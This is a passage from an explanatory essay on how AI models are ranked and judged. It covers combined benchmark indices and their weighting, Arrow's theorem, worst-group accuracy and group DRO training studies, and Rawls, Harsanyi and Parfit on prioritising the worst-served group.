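The single factor is also weaker outside ordinary capability tests. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models.

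### What the weights leave out

Any choice of weights is a judgment about what matters. Vyas, in *LLM Benchmarks*, reports that the Vals AI Index weights economic sectors by their contribution to US GDP, which gives finance (about $2 trillion) more than five times the weight of law (about $360 billion). Those weights may suit an investor but not a legal aid office.

Artificial Analysis has changed how much science counts in its Intelligence Index more than once. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* describes four equally weighted categories in version 4.0, including one for scientific reasoning. By version 4.3 that category counted for 20%, and in version 5.0.1 science counts for 25% again.

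Some of the weights are hard to defend for particular users. A hospital, for example, might care about little besides how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In September the company found that this hallucination rate was 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, but under the weights in version 5.0.1, an improvement of that size adds only about two points to the index.

How to score refusals is another such choice. Under the current rules of the Coding Agent Index, an agent that stops on safety grounds scores zero for that attempt. If it hands the task to another model that completes it, the attempt counts like any other. The index therefore rewards completing the task, regardless of why the agent refused.

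Users also differ in what they can afford. Gordienko and colleagues, whose work on combining rankings comes up below, credit Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) with the objection that leaderboards measure the quality of a model's answers but not their cost. Six years later, the objection still applies to the headline score, though Artificial Analysis now publishes costs beside it. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.25 per task and GPT-5.6 Terra cost $1.40. A business with a million tasks a month would pay $1.15 million more each month for GPT-5.6 Terra.

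Artificial Analysis states in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that a higher score doesn't make an agent the best for every kind of work, and advises people to read the index together with the separate results.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

Accuracy and speed are hard to average because they have no common unit. A publisher can instead rank the models on each measure and combine the rankings, which is the same task as combining ballots in an election.

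Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can fail. They used results from HELM, a project that scores language models on several measures at once. On questions about formal logic, three models ranked as follows:

| | Accuracy | Response time | Length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

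GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote ranks the models in a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. Because they were searching for cycles, this shows that cycles can occur in almost any subject, not that most comparisons produce them.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids the circles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than every model already ranked, Claude fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

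The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models and two tests, his theorem states that no method can meet all these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of test rankings.
- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test always decides the outcome.
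- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.

Majority voting fails the first condition, and averaging ranks fails the last.

The theorem covers only methods that use rankings and ignore the size of the differences, so it does not rule out averages like the Coding Agent Index. An average of percentages never ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, and adding a third model can't reverse the order of two others. But the publisher has to decide how much a point on one test is worth in points on another, which brings back the value judgments. The Epoch index and Arena's ratings are less protected against such reversals because their software fits all models together. Epoch notes that a model's value can shift slightly when data on other models arrives.

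Arrow's theorem also doesn't show that combining rankings will fail on every real benchmark. The theorem requires a method to handle every possible set of rankings, but real tests don't disagree in every possible way. Gordienko and colleagues looked for a pattern called single-peakedness, in which the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. When this pattern holds, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, or 41%. In the other 59%, at least one subject didn't fit the pattern, though majority voting may still have worked in some of those combinations.

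*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out another advantage of majority voting when it works. The result for two models depends only on those two, so adding a third can't change it. A developer can still change it by training for particular tests. But a model that matches or beats a rival on two of nine tests needs three more for a majority, while with an average, a large enough gain on one test could be enough.

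### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied how often such problems matter in practice. They treated each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, and measured each benchmark's diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant. The description of their software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), gives two examples of such changes, adding weak models and altering the metric in ways that shouldn't matter. The choice of divisor for AA-Briefcase could have a similar effect.

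Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. They also judged the rankings of existing benchmarks to be highly unstable under such changes. So although Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, irrelevant changes can still alter the resulting rankings.

This limits the correlation argument. If all tests put the models in the same order, any sensible method would return that order and irrelevant changes would not affect it, but one test would have been enough. Adding tests is most informative when they disagree, but the overall ranking then depends more on the publisher's choices. A narrow index of similar coding tests can therefore support a firmer ranking than a broad index of "intelligence," even though the broad index sounds more authoritative.

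### Why correlation says little about groups

Even if tests were perfectly correlated, a single score could hide large differences between groups of people, as three more invented systems show.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| System H | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| System J | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The scores for the two groups have a correlation of 1. J is the best choice for both, so a buyer who relied on the average would have chosen correctly. But every system scores 20 points lower for Group 2, where the best system only matches the worst system's score for Group 1. Correlation can justify using the average to choose between systems, but it doesn't show whether the chosen system works well enough for everyone who will use it.

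Real group scores don't always follow overall capability closely either. In the NIST tests of face recognition, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. In the emergency dispatch study, however, the newer and generally more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted more strongly to callers' and suspects' identities than Llama 4 Maverick did, so a capability index could not have predicted both results.

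Epoch's factor also reflects only the kinds of test in its collection. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite set of tests can represent general ability, because each test is tied to particular data and a particular context. If nearly all the tests are in English, agreement between their results is no evidence of how well a model works in Yoruba.

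The Intelligence Index mainly tests text in English. Artificial Analysis reports results for other languages in a separate Multilingual Index, based on about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including Yoruba, Swahili and Burmese. The Multilingual Index is more useful to a buyer in Lagos, but it is also a combined score. If each language counts equally, a model that got every Burmese question wrong would lose at most about six points.

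## How do worst-group scores work in practice, and what does raising them cost?

A developer who doesn't want a model to fail a small group can use the worst-group score, instead of the average, to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Most of what researchers know about this comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2022, on models far smaller than today's chatbots. In some of them, worst-group scores rose by tens of points while the average fell by only a few. The gains were much smaller, or absent, on data that researchers had not selected to show the problem.

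### How a shortcut produces a bad group score

Standard training adjusts a model's internal numbers to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. If a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, learning a harder rule that works for all of them lowers the average loss only slightly.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land behind them.

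| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The labels are swapped in that paper's table, but only the order given here fits Sagawa and colleagues' description.

A model that looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%, but it would get every bird in an unusual place wrong. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pictures, so missing all of them lowers the average by just 1.2 points.

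Sagawa and colleagues also used two datasets with shortcuts that nobody had planted. In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a male face is a strong hint that the answer is no. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so a model can guess "contradiction" from those words without comparing the sentences.

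### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on group i, and wᵢ for that group's share of the training examples. The two ways of training then differ as follows:

- Standard training looks for the θ that minimizes w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₖLₖ(θ).
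- Group DRO looks for the θ that minimizes the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₖ(θ).

Group DRO applies the minimax rule during training by minimizing the largest group loss. That loss is also the highest average loss that any mix of the groups could produce, so lowering it protects against any change in the mix, but not against a group that was missing from the training data.

The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

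1. It computes the current loss of each group on a sample of training examples.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, so examples from groups with large weights change the model most.

The next table applies the second step to invented losses, with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for ten rounds.

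| | Loss | Starting weight | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 23.2% | 8.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 25% | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 25% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 25% | 28.0% | 59.4% |

In real training the losses would change. As the model gets better at waterbirds on land, that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing. An earlier version of the method switched to whichever group was worst at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. Their gradual version took less than 5% more computing time than standard training. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model doesn't need one.

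### Gains and costs

Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods and compared their accuracy on new examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The worst-group scores rose by between 11 and 41 points, and the averages fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. The groups differ greatly in size, so a large gain for a small group can correct only a few mistakes. Suppose blond men were the worst-served group in CelebA under standard training. In 1,000 photographs with the same mix as the training data, group DRO would make three or four fewer mistakes about blond men and at least 23 more about everyone else. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a mistake matters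 in each group, and on whether one accepts the moral case for putting the worst-served group first.

The choice of model also depends on whether the mix of groups will stay the same. The CelebA model trained with group DRO has an average accuracy of at least 88.9% on any mix of the four groups, while the other model's could fall to 47.8%.

### Why group DRO failed at first

With the usual training settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI, because the models were large enough to memorize their training examples. Once a model has memorized all 1,387 training photographs of blond men, its loss on that group is close to zero, so the algorithm doesn't raise the group's weight, even though memorizing those photographs doesn't help the model much in classifying new ones.

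Regularization can limit memorization by making it harder for a model to fit its training data exactly. One common form penalizes large values in the model's weights. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues made this penalty a thousand times stronger than usual.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (%) | Training photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual penalty | 99.9 | 41.1 |
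| Group DRO, usual penalty | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4 | 86.7 |

With the strong penalty, the model could no longer fit every training photograph, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. Models from standard training did poorly on the rare group, because errors there had little effect on the average. Group DRO kept training accuracy on the rare group at 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new photographs. Stopping after one pass through the training photographs instead of fifty had a similar effect, with worst-group scores of 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for standard training.

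Regularization alone therefore doesn't help a small group, and here it made standard training worse. A developer who applies group DRO to a large model without regularization may see perfect training scores for every group and wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

Small groups still lose more accuracy on new examples than large ones. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between the training and test pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a number they tuned. The correction is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised the worst-group score from 84.6% to 90.5%, and the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set C too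 high, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

The groups don't have to be exactly right, which matters to developers who have only a rough substitute for the attribute they care about. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as glasses, to make 64 groups. The worst score among the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with standard training.

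### Simple rebalancing and the choice of model

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether developers need a special algorithm by comparing group DRO with two simple ways of balancing the data. One draws training examples from every group equally often, which repeats examples from the rare groups. The other discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds.

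They also added CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. The shortcut available to the model resembles the one in Mitchell and colleagues' toxicity example, where merely mentioning a group made a comment look toxic.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
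| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Discarding examples did nearly as well as group DRO on average, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because words like "never" appear in relatively few of its sentences, so the shortcut is too mild to justify discarding most of the data.

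Throwing away 95% of the pictures can help, and *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a mathematical explanation for a simple type of classifier. It proves that cutting every group to the same size can lower the worst group's error when the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

In the table's first row, standard training scored 85.5% for the worst group in Waterbirds, far above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got. The two teams' set-ups differed in several ways. In particular, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely, trying 50 combinations of training settings for each method and data set. They kept the version with the best worst-group score on a validation set, which is data held back for choosing between versions.

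Choosing models by average validation accuracy instead lowered the mean worst-group score by 15.6 points for standard training and 14.9 points for group DRO. Group DRO then scored 65.6%, below the 73.5% that standard training reached when models were chosen by worst-group score. In these tests, the score used to choose the model mattered more than the training method. A developer who already trains several versions of a model could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing among them by worst-group score, without changing the training.

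This still requires group labels for the validation set, and enough examples from each group. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a more balanced validation set. A random fifth of the original pictures would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single mistake would have changed that group's score by seven points. With so few examples, noise can easily lead a developer to choose the wrong version.

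### A benchmark with worst-group rankings

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brought these scores into a public benchmark with leaderboards. The benchmark has ten data sets from areas such as medicine, wildlife monitoring and programming. The main score for four of them is a worst-group score or a low percentile.

| | Task | Main score | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
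| CivilComments | Spot toxic comments | Accuracy for the worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| FMoW | Identify land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.39 |

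For Amazon, Koh and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy on each reviewer's reviews and report the value that about nine in ten reviewers exceed. The minimum over so many reviewers would probably come from someone with a few unusual reviews. For CivilComments, they look at eight kinds of comment, such as those that mention Muslims or women. For each kind, they calculate accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments, then report the lowest of the sixteen results.

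Models trained the standard way averaged 92.2% accuracy on CivilComments but only 56.0% on the worst group. On Amazon, their average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy at the 10th percentile was 53.8%.

Group DRO helped only on CivilComments, and even there its worst-group score was 22 points below the average score for standard training. It scored lower than standard training on the other nine data sets, though some of the differences were tiny. This fits the limits of the method, because reweighting the training groups cannot make up for groups that are missing from training. The groups in the CivilComments test also appear in its training data, while the other data sets test models on hospitals, countries, reviewers or years that were absent from training.

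### Hospital patients

The largest test on real groups of people also had the most discouraging results. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used hospital records from three databases to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The largest database covered 212,140 patients at Stanford.

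One study compared standard training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group performance, and five versions of group distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With few exceptions, none of these methods beat standard training, either overall or for any single group.

Most of the exceptions were in calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual rates. When models predicted deaths at Stanford, balanced sampling cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. But using group DRO with age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

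Deciding which group is worst off is part of the difficulty. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in the hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave every patient the death rate of their age group would have a loss of about 0.17 for the older patients and 0.04 for the younger ones, because rare events add little to the loss. Group DRO would keep raising the older group's weight even if nobody could predict that group's deaths any better.

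Another measure, the AUC, gives the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. By this measure, the model trained in the standard way did equally badly for the oldest patients and those aged 18 to 29, scoring 0.73. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, the version of group DRO that adjusted the loss for each group's death rate did the least damage, and a version guided by the AUC did the most, so choosing a fairer measure doesn't solve the problem by itself.

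Methods that worked well on Waterbirds may have failed on patients because hospital records lack information a doctor would need to predict a death, and reweighting can't add it. Every Waterbirds picture shows the bird, so the model can learn the right rule if training stops rewarding the shortcut. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the groups concerned, or more informative data about each patient. They also caution that their data sets were large and that the special methods might have helped more if the imbalances between groups had been more extreme.

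Later work on speech recognition had better results. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts group DRO to software that transcribes several languages. It lowered the word error rate for the worst-served language by 22.3% with one model and 11.8% with another. These are relative reductions, so an error rate of 50% would fall to about 39% with the first model and 44% with the second. The average error rate rose slightly for one of the models.

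### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers tune chatbots by having people compare pairs of responses and training the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Many first train a reward model to predict how much people will like a response. *PAFO* (2026) describes the familiar problem that a reward model trained on everyone's choices mainly learns what the majority wants.

Raising the worst group's score can lower the average much more here than it did with Waterbirds. Suppose 80% of users want a brief answer to some question and 20% want a detailed one. A model that always gives the brief answer satisfies 80% of users and none of the other 20%. If the model doesn't know who is asking, it maximizes the worst group's score by giving each answer half of the time. Each group is then satisfied 50% of the time, so the average falls from 80% to 50%. No single policy can satisfy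 everyone because the groups want different answers to the same question, whereas each Waterbirds picture had one correct answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) accepts this trade-off. It argues that one reward model can't represent groups with different preferences, so it learns a separate reward for each group and trains a single language model to maximize the lowest reward. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid part of the conflict by adding the user's group to the prompt, which lets the model answer each group differently. They skip the reward model and update group weights much as Sagawa and colleagues do. On global opinion data, they report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller gaps between groups. They also warn that the strict worst-group objective may be too cautious and lower the average.

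Both methods require knowing which group each preference came from. For many companies that is the hardest part, as the product teams in Madaio and colleagues' study found. Work on the problem continues with *TPO* (October 2026), which trains language models to withstand simultaneous changes in the mix of groups, the prompts, and people's stated preferences.

### Tasks as groups

Some of the clearest recent gains in language models' worst-group scores are for groups of tasks, not groups of people. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained small models on several kinds of reasoning problem at once, including number puzzles, logic puzzles and mathematics. Their method's accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than that of GRPO, a popular training method, and 6 points higher than that of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its average accuracy remained competitive.

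Ramesh, Ji and colleagues couldn't simply reuse the algorithm from Waterbirds. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If the responses are all right or all wrong, there are no differences to learn from and the loss is zero. A task the model always fails can therefore have the same loss as one it has mastered. So they set the task weights by the model's scores instead of its loss. They also adjusted the sampling so that tasks with many zero-loss problems still got their intended share of the training.

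Always favoring the worst task also put almost all the weight on one task until a different one became worse, and the number puzzles got almost no weight after the early steps. The final method also accounts for how fast each task's score is improving, so a weak task that is already catching up doesn't take too much weight from the others. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems sorted by difficulty.

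### Measuring against what is achievable

In both the hospital study and the reasoning tasks, the worst-group objective can waste effort on a group whose score has little room to rise. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a related objection in a different setting, where the worst case is the least favorable of several plausible reward models. It argues that the worst-case value isn't always the right benchmark and uses regret instead, which is how far a result falls short of the best one possible.

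The same idea can be applied to groups, as two more invented systems show.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-group score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 62 | 92 | | |
| System K | 60 | 90 | 60 | 2 |
| System L | 61 | 75 | 61 | 17 |

L's worst-group score is one point higher than K's, but its score for Group 2 is far below the best achievable. K is within two points of the best achievable score for both groups, so a developer who minimized the largest regret would choose K.

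It is hard to find out what score is achievable for each group. *PAFO* trains a separate reward model for each minority group and treats it as the best possible model for that group. That may be reasonable when a group has plenty of data. But in the hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues studied, separate models for each group generally did no better than one model trained on everybody, so a specialized model can set the target too low.

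## Should a system be judged by its worst-served group?

Raising the lowest group score often lowers the average, so a developer has to decide whether a gain for some people makes up for a loss to others. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades. John Rawls made the best-known case for putting the worst-off first in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the economist John Harsanyi replied that society should maximize average welfare. Some of their arguments apply to software better than others.

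### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, position or talents. He argues that they would adopt the difference principle, and so judge each possible set of institutions by how well the least advantaged do under it.

The same thought experiment applies to systems A and B, the first invented pair. A scored 95 for the largest group and 50 for the smallest, while B scored 91 and 80. People who didn't know which group they would belong to might well choose B, even though A has the higher average.

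That version appeals to caution about risk, which Rawls did not want to rely on. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without the second. Another possible basis is what people could justify to each other. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes Rawls's view that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that people owe to history and accident.

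The weights in a micro-average often depend on accidents of who was included in the data, such as the small share of darker-skinned women in the old face collections. A developer could hardly justify a product's failures to those women by saying that the failures barely affected its average score. But the developer could answer this complaint by weighting each group by its real share of users. Maximin, which judges a system by its worst-served group, also requires the assumption that gains to a large group can't make up for losses to a small one, because the gains and losses fall to different people.

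*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) lists three limits Rawls placed on the principle, all of which matter for software. The principle covers only the basic structure of society, it works alongside principles that require equal liberty and equal opportunity, and it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group instead of the single worst-off individual. The last limit makes it resemble a worst-group score, which is also an average over a group's members.

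The first limit is harder to reconcile with using Rawls's principle to judge a product. His followers still disagree about how far the principle reaches. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of property and contract law but not to all of the law on compensation for injuries, which the two scholars he answers would include. Software that decides who receives welfare payments is much closer to the basic structure of society than a photo app is, so Rawls's argument applies to it with more force.

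### Minimax in machine learning

Group DRO already puts the worst-served group first during training. Other researchers measure fairness by the largest group loss instead of by the differences between groups. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) found this clearly preferable to equal outcomes on some data sets. The paper's method works with overall errors or with false positives or false negatives alone. A relaxed version allows a somewhat larger worst-group loss in return for better overall accuracy.

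*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) considers only models on the Pareto front, where no group's error can fall without another group's rising. Suppose the error rates for two groups are 10% and 20% under the first model, 20% and 20% under the second, and 12% and 18% under the third. The second model is off the front because the first is better for one group and no worse for the other. A developer following the paper's rule would choose the third model over the first because its worst-group error is lower (18% against 20%).

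### Users who leave

A company may have a commercial reason to watch its worst-served group, even if it rejects Rawls's view. People who get poor results may stop using a product, and then they no longer count in its average.

Suppose a system starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups and always scores 90 for Group 1 and 60 for Group 2. In each round, the percentage of a group's users who stay equals its score, and nobody new joins.

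| | Group 1 users | Group 2 users | Average score over remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75.0 |
| After 1 round | 900 | 600 | 78.0 |
| After 5 rounds | 590 | 78 | 86.5 |
| After 10 rounds | 349 | 6 | 89.5 |

The average rises by 14.5 points without any improvement for anyone.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) shows that retraining makes this worse. As a group shrinks, it has less influence on the average loss, so the next version of the model works less well for its members and more of them leave. The paper simulates this with two groups that start at the same size and a model that is initially fair to both. After 500 rounds of standard training, one group has almost disappeared from the data.

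This is a good reason to distrust an average over current users, but a weaker reason to adopt maximin. If a company had kept the original weights of one half each and kept testing the system on both groups, its average would have stayed at 75. The argument also depends on people being able to leave. Border software that keeps failing to recognize some travelers won't lose them as users, because they can't switch to another system.

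### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin ignores probabilities and so would forbid even crossing a street. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

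This objection is strong against maximin as a rule for personal risks, but weaker against judging a system by its worst-served group. The traveler accepts a small risk for their own benefit, while the members of System A's smallest group are certain to get poor service so that other people benefit. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not technical decision theory. Harsanyi's model expresses impersonality, and Rawls's expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

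In Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, people assume they have an equal chance of ending up as anyone in society, and they choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much outcomes matter to them. They therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. If every correct answer were equally valuable, they would choose System A, which averages 91.25, over System B, which averages 90.0.

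But accuracy and utility can differ. A system that is right half of the time may be useless, because people would have to check everything it told them. If a score of 50 has no utility for the smallest group and the other scores keep their value, A's average drops to 88.75 (0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 85), which is below B's. A follower of Harsanyi could therefore also choose B. Much of the disagreement about group scores may be about how much harm a low score does, which evaluators can investigate without settling the philosophical question.

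Harsanyi's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, so a trivial gain for them outweighs any loss to everyone else. In one example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. With treatment, the first, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the second patient, because that patient is worse off.

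Rawls replied in his 1974 paper that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi rejected this distinction. A health service makes the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people when it allocates staff and money, and he saw no reason why morality should change once enough people are involved. He also argued, against Rawls, that if a decision must be justified to each person, the patient who missed a full recovery would have a legitimate complaint too. This objection succeeds against strict maximin, but it does not show that the worst-off should get no priority.

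Harsanyi thought utilitarianism and Rawls's maximin rule would usually recommend much the same policies. He accepted maximin as a convenient approximation in areas such as taxation because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's welfare. Kenneth Arrow, who proved the theorem on combining rankings, also argued that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that makes modest claims about measuring welfare.

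### Levelling down

Helping the worst-served group and closing the gap between groups can require opposite decisions, though people often confuse the two. Parfit explains why with his levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would make sighted and blind people equal, but it would help nobody, so it is hard to find anything good in it.

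Some egalitarians accept that conclusion. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He still would not blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) replies that people should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons for thinking an outcome better or worse, even if it reaches the right overall verdict.

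Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He points out that people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. In the same way, helping someone who is badly off would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. The Priority View therefore gives no reason to harm people who are doing well. Parfit regards Rawls's difference principle as an extreme version of this view, so it too concerns how well the worst-off do, not the distance between groups.

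Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the levelling-down objection to AI. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first improves the results for Black patients by flagging more of the uncertain cases as high risk, until the false alarms become too costly. The developer then closes the remaining gap by marking some white patients as low risk. With invented figures, the steps look like this:

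| Future cancers caught | White patients | Black patients | Gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 70% | 20 | 70 |
| After flagging more Black patients | 90% | 80% | 10 | 80 |
| After flagging fewer white patients | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80 |

The last step causes another 100 missed cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, and no Black patient benefits. Both steps narrow the gap, but only the first improves the worst-group score. A developer trying to narrow the gap would therefore have a reason to take the harmful last step, while one trying to improve the worst-group score would not.

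This can happen without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness target. Changing decisions the model was unsure about meets the target with the least loss of accuracy, since many of those decisions were wrong anyway. Both groups have uncertain cases, so the method raises the rate for one group and lowers it for the other. Raising only the lower rate would require changing decisions the model was more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more.

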